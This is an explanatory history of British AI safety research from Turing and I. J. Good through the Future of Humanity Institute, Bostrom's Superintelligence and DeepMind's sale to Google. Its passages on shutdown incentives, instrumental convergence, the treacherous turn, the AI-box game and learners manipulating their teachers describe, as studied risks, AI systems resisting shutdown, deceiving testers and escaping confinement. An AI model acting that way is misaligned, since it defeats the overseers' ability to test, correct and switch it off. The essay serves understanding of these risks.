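# The growth of British AI safety research, 2005 to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

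## What was AI safety in 2005, and what did Britain already have?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ones more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. For example, researchers test whether a system will let its operators switch it off. In 2005 hardly anyone did such work for a living, and Britain's main contribution was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small philosophy institute that opened at Oxford that year. By the end of 2023 Britain had the largest cluster of AI safety work outside California. Its government had set up the first state body for testing advanced AI and had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War.

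Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. A chess computer can only play chess, whereas an AGI could also draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, give the example of a system that learns to reduce *reported* crime when its makers wanted less crime. They add that a system can be aligned with one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system aligned with a tyrant would still be dangerous.

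An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, such as the risk from a virus engineered to kill everyone. AI governance means studying and making rules, institutions and agreements for developing and using AI, such as a norm among laboratories against publishing dangerous models.

Work on AI safety divides roughly into philosophy and strategy, technical research, and governance. Philosophers and strategists ask what could go wrong and which dangers matter most. Technical researchers study AI systems using mathematics and experiments. For example, Nate Soares and colleagues, whose result Burden and colleagues summarise, asked how much value a machine should place on its own shutdown. If the value is too low, the machine has reason to resist being switched off. If it is too high, the machine has reason to provoke its overseers into pressing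 the off-switch. A machine that is exactly indifferent has reason to gamble, because it loses nothing if a gamble fails and it is shut down. People in governance would ask who may build such a machine and who checks its off-switch. In 2005 nearly all the existing work was philosophy and strategy.

### British forerunners

Alan Turing, the mathematician who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer before the war and broke German ciphers during it, raised the idea of an off-switch in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May of that year. He supposed that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The passage appears in many later discussions, including *Is There Danger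 Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a lecture by a British AI researcher who thought most talk of superintelligence was closer to science fiction than to science. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes Turing's estimate that the prospect was remote but "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Turing also wrote that people should then expect the machines to take control. He did not propose a research programme to go with the warning.

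Irving John ("Jack") Good, Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park for much of the war, made a fuller argument. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he was one of seven people who helped design the second version of the Colossus codebreaking computer in 1943. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* traces the argument to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early program that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. Good came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. He gave the first talks on the idea two years later, and they grew into a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

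1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
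5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument follows mostly from his definition until it reaches the intelligence explosion, which requires a further assumption about how gains change from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. If each generation instead adds the same percentage, ability compounds without limit. Good's premises are compatible with both. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded FHI, later expressed the issue as dI/dt = O/R, where intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it, *R*. If a machine supplies its own effort in proportion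 to its intelligence, growth is exponential when the difficulty stays constant but only linear when the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Wilks called the equation decorative because nobody can say how *O* or *R* changes over time. That is a fair objection to using it for forecasting, but it doesn't settle whether gains would shrink or compound, a question Good skipped.

Good had an answer to why anyone would build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that for double the cost the same machine "could exhibit ultraintelligence". He gave no evidence for the figure. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would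 build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The condition about docility is the important part for AI safety, but Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave it out. Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people could learn the method only from a machine that was already cooperative. The American writer Vernor Vinge complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences. Wilks, by contrast, saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would be hostile. He argued that it might revere humanity, since people in most religions revere their creator. The analogy is weak because worshippers generally believe their creator is greater than they are, and a superintelligence would know that its makers were not greater than itself.

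Good became more pessimistic with age. His 1965 paper opened by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. Barrat found a 1998 biographical note among Good's papers in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. By then Good had lived in Virginia for three decades.

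The association Good wanted seems never to have appeared, but a friend from Bletchley, Donald Michie, came close to starting something like it. Michie directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. In June 1972 he and nine others, most of them computer scientists from universities and industry, met at a villa on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of their research. Their reading included Good's 1965 paper. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The dangers the group listed have dated little: people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, political megalomaniacs might use the machines, and nations might fall into "cut-throat competition". The participants then signed a conclusion in which they recommended no action and said the technology needed more time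 to develop.

Many specialists at the time took the fear seriously. In the same year, Michie reported a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives the results. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave very little detail about his method, so the exact split deserves little weight.

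Powell attributes the group's caution partly to money. The mathematician James Lighthill had just submitted a report to the British government that criticised Michie's research in particular and urged a shift of AI funding away from building robots. Michie had a budget to defend, which gave him reason to discuss AI's benefits as well as its threats, and Powell shows the conference's scope widening to include benefits as the Lighthill affair unfolded. Michie still asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to arrange further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each attempt failed for lack of funds or interest. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. A philosopher at a British university took up the subject more than thirty years later.

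Shortly before that, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a professor at Cambridge, made human extinction a respectable topic for a general audience with *Our Final Century*, published in May 2003. Rees had wanted a question mark in the title, but he recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* that the publisher deleted it. The book's best-known sentence, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?*, put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation on Earth would survive to the end of the century. Those odds cover any collapse of civilisation, including one from which people recovered, which would not be an existential catastrophe. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* treated the number as largely guesswork, which seems right, since Rees had no data that could yield such a probability.

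In 2003 Rees was Britain's best-known voice on human extinction, but AI had a minor place in his case. The Independent's reviewer mentions super-intelligent robots among the threats, beside genetically modified organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines. *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), his newspaper summary of the argument, discusses nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and the lone fanatic who might release one, but does not mention AI. Rees was openly sceptical about the "singularity", the name that Vinge and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave to a future moment when machines outrun human understanding. Burden and colleagues quote him placing the two men at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it, and comparing their belief to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. Rees later changed his emphasis and helped to found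 a Cambridge centre that studies AI among other risks.

### The field in 2005

The main organisation working on the problem was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American group outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives the purpose the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In other words, its founders meant to set off Good's intelligence explosion themselves and make it go well. Yudkowsky expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to gain almost absolute physical power over the world, so he thought the outcome depended on its being "Friendly", by which he meant benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity.

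Yudkowsky's early designs gave a machine the goal of becoming more friendly and let it revise its idea of friendliness from experience. He then proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement would be enough. He came to regard most of what he had written before 2002 as obsolete. The institute gave up trying to build the machine. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

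The field's experiments were informal. In the "AI box" game, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out. Timelines Wiki lists two games in 2002 and a third in August 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in all three times. Three games between acquaintances, with a human playing the AI, prove little about machines, but they give a fair idea of how few resources the field had.

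Much of the audience came from transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to extend their abilities and lifespans. Transhumanists gathered online, where the extropians, an American group devoted to limitless progress, had run an email list since 1991 (IEET, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*). Britain already had a link to the movement through Bostrom, a transhumanist in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He wrote *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) for the World Transhumanist Association under an Oxford address. In the same year he published the paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its makers gave it no other goal.

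The paperclip example depends on an approach new to the subject. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated an advanced AI as an agent that multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each available action and picks the action with the highest total. If the agent values only paperclips, people's welfare adds nothing to the total. Researchers went on to dispute for years whether real AI systems would behave this way, and Burden and colleagues observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do so. But this model gave people working on the subject in 2005 something they could reason about in place of speculation about the future.

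In 2005, universities paid little attention to AI safety. That autumn the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics, a field mostly concerned with how to give robots and programs moral rules. Almost nobody held an academic post for studying what might happen if machines overtook people. The argument that they might had existed in Britain since 1965, but efforts to build on it in the 1970s had failed.

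### A second centre

The San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley and Silicon Valley, became the main centre of AI safety. Calling Britain the second centre means that it ranked behind only the Bay Area in the number of people doing the work, the organisations that employed them, and influence on AI companies and governments. People and organisations can be counted once there is agreement on who belongs, but influence takes more judgement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, dates British concern about catastrophic risk from AI to around 2012. The concern is decades older, but that date fits the period when companies and politicians began to take notice.

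- 2005: Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind in London.
- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk begins at Cambridge.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence begins, with its base in Cambridge.
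- 2017: The Centre for the Governance of AI begins as a programme of the Oxford institute.
- 2021: The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves the university.
- Spring 2023: The British government announces the team that becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

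## How did an Oxford institute make AI risk a research subject?

James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned philanthropist, thought the twenty-first century would be make-or-break for humanity, and in the early 2000s he planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom heard of the plan from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made the case for his own subject to the university's development office. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Ough repeats a story among former staff that the university then seated Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford its largest donation up to then. A small part of it funded FHI for three years, with Bostrom as director and three salaried researchers.

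On its website, the new institute promised "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", but its first large project was much narrower. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre to study cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other techniques for improving memory or concentration. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, writes in the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the team delivered the papers its funder expected and used the project as cover for the questions it cared about more. Outside academics sat on the hiring panels, which pushed the institute towards conventional candidates and papers. Sandberg quotes a forum commenter who blamed the lack of unrestricted money for "some work that is less relevant to the important problems".

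Bostrom and Sandberg would likely have studied human enhancement even without the grants, though the grants determined how much time it took up. Both had belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group, and Sandberg calls enhancement "a natural fit" for the institute.

FHI next turned to global catastrophic risks and held a conference on them in 2008. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book of essays on the subject that year, covering dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and wrote a chapter on AI for the book. Scholars of these dangers had worked in separate fields until then, and the conference gave them a common subject that included AI.

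AI became a higher priority for the institute by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. Meanwhile the debate on human enhancement had settled into fixed positions, so the institute had less reason to keep working on it. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, where participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind months earlier, gave a talk there. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical work on AI safety.

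In December 2012 FHI hosted the annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI. Immediately afterwards it held its own two-day meeting at St Anne's College on AGI's risks and impacts, which the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* described as the second part of the same event. Researchers at the first conference could therefore easily stay to hear from people who were worried about AGI.

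### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The book covers many routes to such a machine and many ways of living with it, but its argument that superintelligence is dangerous has four steps.

Bostrom's argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine could be brilliant at chemistry and persuasion and use both to make paperclips. Critics object that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that paperclips aren't worth the trouble. But on Bostrom's definition, a machine could accurately predict what people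 value without caring about it. Philosophers who believe that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them can still reject this reply. The thesis gives reason to doubt that intelligence brings goodness with it, but it concerns only which minds are possible. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so the thesis doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would develop the same "drives" to preserve themselves, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom developed this idea, which he called instrumental convergence. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that looks for cancer drugs both do better with more computers, and both fail if someone switches them off. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people without having a hostile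 goal.

The main objection is that this reasoning applies to agents that pursue a goal as far as it will go, and nobody has to build those. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to develop many specialised services, each of which completes a limited task and has no plans beyond it. Defenders of Bostrom reply that a machine with a goal it will still be pursuing tomorrow has a reason to keep running until then, even if it doesn't maximise anything perfectly. They add that customers will pay for systems that manage long projects without supervision. A weaker form of Drexler's point still holds, because developers choose how much independence to give a machine and can choose well or badly.

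A machine with a bad goal and a drive to survive is a great threat only if people cannot outmatch it. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whether it does depends on how its developers' head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it lasts ten years, the six-month gap is only a twentieth of the takeoff, and governments have years to react.

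Sceptics expect a takeoff closer to the ten years, since better AI requires chips, factories and experiments, and ideas leak between competitors. Bostrom thought a takeoff of days or months more likely than one of decades, partly because an operator can copy working software onto thousands of machines at once. He also warned that a world of several competing superintelligences might go badly for people too. Still, this step matters more than any other. If a badly designed machine gets far ahead of the rest, its makers have no second attempt. If no machine gets far ahead, a badly designed one could still cause a terrible accident, but others could contain it and learn from it.

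The remaining problem is control, and Bostrom argues that testing a machine in confinement and switching it off if it misbehaves would not solve it. A machine with bad goals does best by behaving well until it is too strong to stop, so a safe machine and a dangerous one would both behave well in a test. Bostrom calls this problem the "treacherous turn". He also thought it inadequate to give the machine a modest goal, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. Burden and colleagues explain that the machine can never be quite certain it has made exactly a million, so it keeps gaining a little by counting them again and has a reason to turn ever more of the planet into counting equipment.

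Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant but would still act on the goal it actually had. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people mean from text, so designers no longer need to spell out a goal in code, as much of the early discussion assumed they would. But designers still need to know whether a system will act on its understanding when nobody is checking.

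### Paying a machine not to mind

Many AI researchers doubted that any of this was science. Sandberg says that FHI's staff responded by taking part in AI conferences and publishing there. Armstrong had already made one of the earliest attempts to express part of the control problem mathematically. FHI published the result in a technical report series that its *Archived Papers* describes as a place for work too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for journals.

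Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with explosives beside it and a person holding the detonator as a precaution. A clever AI that means to misbehave will first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that the AI loses nothing if the explosion happens. It would then have no reason to interfere with the detonator. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's goals.

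Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It makes 100 if it runs all day, but only 20 if its operators shut it down at noon. A coin toss at noon decides which happens, so the agent can expect to make 60 on average. If it could rig the coin against shutdown by giving up 5 paperclips, it would do so, because it would then make about 95.

Armstrong's correction adds an amount to the agent's score whenever shutdown happens. This amount is the value of carrying on minus the value of being shut down, here 100 − 20 = 80. In his notation the new utility is *v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀), where *u* is the old utility, and *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) are the expected values with and without the shutdown event, given the same history up to that moment.

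| The agent's plan | Expected score without payment | Expected score with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | 60 | 100 |
| Spend 5 to make shutdown almost impossible | about 95 | 95 |
| Spend 5 to make shutdown almost certain | about 15 | 95 |

With the added reward, the agent does best to leave the coin alone, because it gains nothing by preventing or causing its shutdown. Armstrong proved that this holds in general for decisions the agent makes before the event.

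The designers have to recalculate the value of shutdown as circumstances change, or the agent will gamble, a problem that Soares and colleagues later raised about indifferent machines. Suppose the designers permanently fix the value of shutdown at 100, and the agent can stake its whole day's output, also worth 100, on an even bet that yields 200 or nothing. If it wins, it carries on, and if it loses, it gets itself shut down and receives 100. The bet is worth 150 on average, so the agent takes it. Under Armstrong's formula, losing the bet makes carrying on worth nothing, so shutdown is also worth nothing and the agent gains nothing on average by betting.

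Another weakness is that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its off-switch, so it would melt the switch down if that yielded one more paperclip. Armstrong also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might keep the correction but defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value it places on misbehaving in situations the correction doesn't cover. The largest difficulty is that the method assumes engineers can edit a utility function, and the neural networks in today's AI systems contain no such function.

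*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied indifference to machines that learn their values from people. Such a machine has an incentive to manipulate its teachers, because learning new values would interfere with pursuing its current ones. The reports solved small problems under generous assumptions, but other researchers could check the proofs and find faults in them, which they could not do with a warning.

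### Asking the experts

FHI researchers also began asking specialists when they expected human-level AI, to answer people who thought it too remote to worry about. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at the first Winter Intelligence Conference by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, but about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a much more demanding standard in 2016, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A larger team led by Katja Grace repeated that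 question in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

| Asked in | Source | Replies | Year for a 10% chance | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 (about 41%) | 2028 | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 |
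| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 2011 poll covered people who had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, and its organisers advised taking it "with a large grain of salt". Asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, respondents gave dates from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never be developed.

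Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider range of people but had the same problem. Of their 170 replies, 72 came from people at the Oxford AGI conferences of 2012, most of whom were committed to building AGI. Only 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association answered. Of the hundred most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median date was 2050, ten years later than the overall median. Opinions on the danger differed more. The average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity was 31% across all respondents and 21% among the most-cited authors. *Superintelligence* gave the overall dates in its first chapter, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

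The response rate matters because if skeptics stay away, the remaining forecasts come out too early. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To test whether non-response skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for a reply and got three. They found no sign that it had, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

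Grace and colleagues did more to avoid a biased sample. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, left the subject out of the invitation and offered payment. They then compared respondents with 399 people who had not replied, and found little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country. The comparison rules out a sample skewed towards students, for example, but it may still have been skewed towards people who already found the subject interesting.

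The wording of the questions was a bigger problem than the sample. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the figure was 122 years, though occupations consist of tasks and the dates should nearly coincide. Respondents also gave later dates when the researchers named a year and asked for a probability than when they named a probability and asked for a year. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. Sandberg concedes that the answers are a poor basis for a forecast, but he thinks the field's attitudes are worth recording in their own right.

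The 2016 survey results on researchers' attitudes helped FHI's cause. The median machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, against 12% who wanted less. Bostrom could no longer be dismissed as alone in his concern, but the researchers gave little support to his argument for a fast takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

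The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years closer over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for all occupations went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116, so the puzzling gap between the dates for tasks and jobs remained. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel in April and May 2026 expected AGI by 2050, provided it arrives this century. That panel used another definition, which leaves out physical work. Half of a group that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes as junior AI professionals expected human-level AI by 2030.

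## How much was safety part of DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google?

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote about the dangers of superintelligence before the company existed. When the founders sold DeepMind in 2014, they asked Google for limits on how it could use their technology. Google kept its promise to leave the company in London, but the limit on military use and the oversight board both failed.

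Legg, a New Zealander, took a doctorate in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The two wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, and they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any task that a computer could simulate and that gives rewards totaling at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward there. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. A perfect score adds 0.25 to the agent's intelligence if that program is 2 bits long, and about 0.03 if it is 5 bits long. Nobody can use the formula as a test, because no program can compute *K* for every environment and the sum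 covers infinitely many environments.

Under the formula, an agent scores well by collecting whatever rewards its environment gives, whether for curing a disease or for making paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis later separated intelligence from good goals in the same way. At the end of his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to holding absolute power and that people should prepare for it carefully. In 2011, with DeepMind less than a year old, he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He said the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, twelve years earlier than the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

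### From a lecture to a company

After his doctorate, Legg moved to the Gatsby unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist, also worked there. They bonded at a lecture in 2009. Both wanted to build AGI, a goal few of their colleagues thought sensible.

They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since they were young. Hassabis pitched the company to Suleyman over a game of poker, according to a blog summary (tianpan.co, 2026) of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Suleyman knew less about AI than the other two founders, but he pressed hardest for outside oversight.

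DeepMind first raised about £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from the American investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was a major donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky introduced him to Hassabis and Legg. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and grew alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky, became an investor and adviser. DeepMind's first money therefore came partly from the small circle of people who already took the dangers of superintelligence seriously. They also found the company's goal believable, which most investors in 2010 did not, so their support is weak evidence that they invested out of concern for safety. Mallaby reports that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was unfashionable.

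Thiel wanted the company in Silicon Valley. Hassabis persuaded him that London was a good location, mainly because it had scientists whom no rival was trying to hire. Hassabis still held that view after the company became famous. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, found him "very happy" to stay.

Hassabis also had a theory of how to make AGI safely. Mallaby describes him imagining elite scientists gathering at a secluded research centre, a little like the Manhattan Project, to concentrate on getting superintelligence right. This idea follows from the worry about takeoff in Bostrom's book. If several laboratories are racing, each loses ground by stopping to test its system, whereas a single project with a long lead has time to stop. One weakness is that everyone else must accept who runs the project. The plan also gives any group that considers itself more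 careful than its rivals a reason to hurry.

### The sale

DeepMind was soon short of money. Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012 because he thought the company was too expensive and its subject too mainstream. Hassabis disliked spending time raising funds, and the research needed far more computing power than a start-up could buy.

Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and may have prompted Google's interest. Musk then tried to buy the company himself. Facebook offered more than Google. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Facebook down because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed no more excited about AI than about virtual reality or 3D printing, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. So the founders gave up a higher price, but safety was not the main reason.

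Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and did not announce the price. The technology site Recode reported $400 million, and The Information, another technology site, reported more than $500 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, then worth about $650 million, and tianpan.co also gives $650 million.

The founders asked for three things besides money:

- Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.
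- A board including outsiders would oversee AGI.
- DeepMind would stay in London.

Google has never published the agreement, so it is uncertain exactly how binding it is. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition terms ruled out military and intelligence uses. In August 2024, TIME described this as a promise that DeepMind's leaders had extracted. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, that the parties had signed a separate Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would have given the board control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it.

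That last term was very unusual for a company to accept, since AGI was the point of the purchase. But it would take effect only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI, and there was (and is) no agreed test for that. Until then the board had little to decide. The agreement was also hard to enforce, because after the sale the people best placed to complain about a breach worked for Google. The founders could hardly have avoided this problem.

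### One meeting

The board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in California. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. DeepMind's leaders treated the attendees as people who shared their concern about AI and explained the company's plans to them.

That December, Musk and the investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that would also try to build AGI, with Hoffman and Thiel among its backers. Hassabis felt betrayed, and Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman used what they had heard to "double-cross him". Musk had argued with Page about the dangers of AI, and Page had called it "speciesist" to worry that machines might replace people. After losing DeepMind to Google, Musk did not want Page's company to control the technology.

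Hassabis and Musk could both cite safety, since Hassabis thought a single careful project was the best protection and Musk thought the danger lay in a single project that belonged to Google. People whom DeepMind had invited in as overseers founded OpenAI, which ended the hope of one careful project with no serious rival. DeepMind's founders had picked board members for their knowledge and influence, and such people were also the most likely to start a competitor.

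The board never met again. TIME reports that Google replaced it with the AI Principles, company-wide rules published in 2018. Google wrote these rules itself and could change them.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating with Alphabet, the parent company Google had created in 2015, for partial independence under a plan called Project Mario. The proposed board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups among the options DeepMind put forward.

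If each member had one vote and a majority decided, five votes would have carried a motion, so either side would have needed two of the three independents to outvote the other. This was a much stronger safeguard than the 2014 board, because it would have operated straight away and covered ordinary decisions as well as AGI. Alphabet therefore had much more to lose by agreeing, since it would have gone on paying for a laboratory whose board could outvote it.

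Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. Its 2019 accounts show a loss of about £477 million, its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, who had taken AGI seriously, had withdrawn from daily management. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015 and Alphabet's since 2019, was more interested in nearer-term uses of AI, and Mallaby describes tension between him and Hassabis from about 2017. AI was also becoming more valuable to Google's products, so Alphabet had more to lose each year by granting DeepMind independence. Singh reports that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

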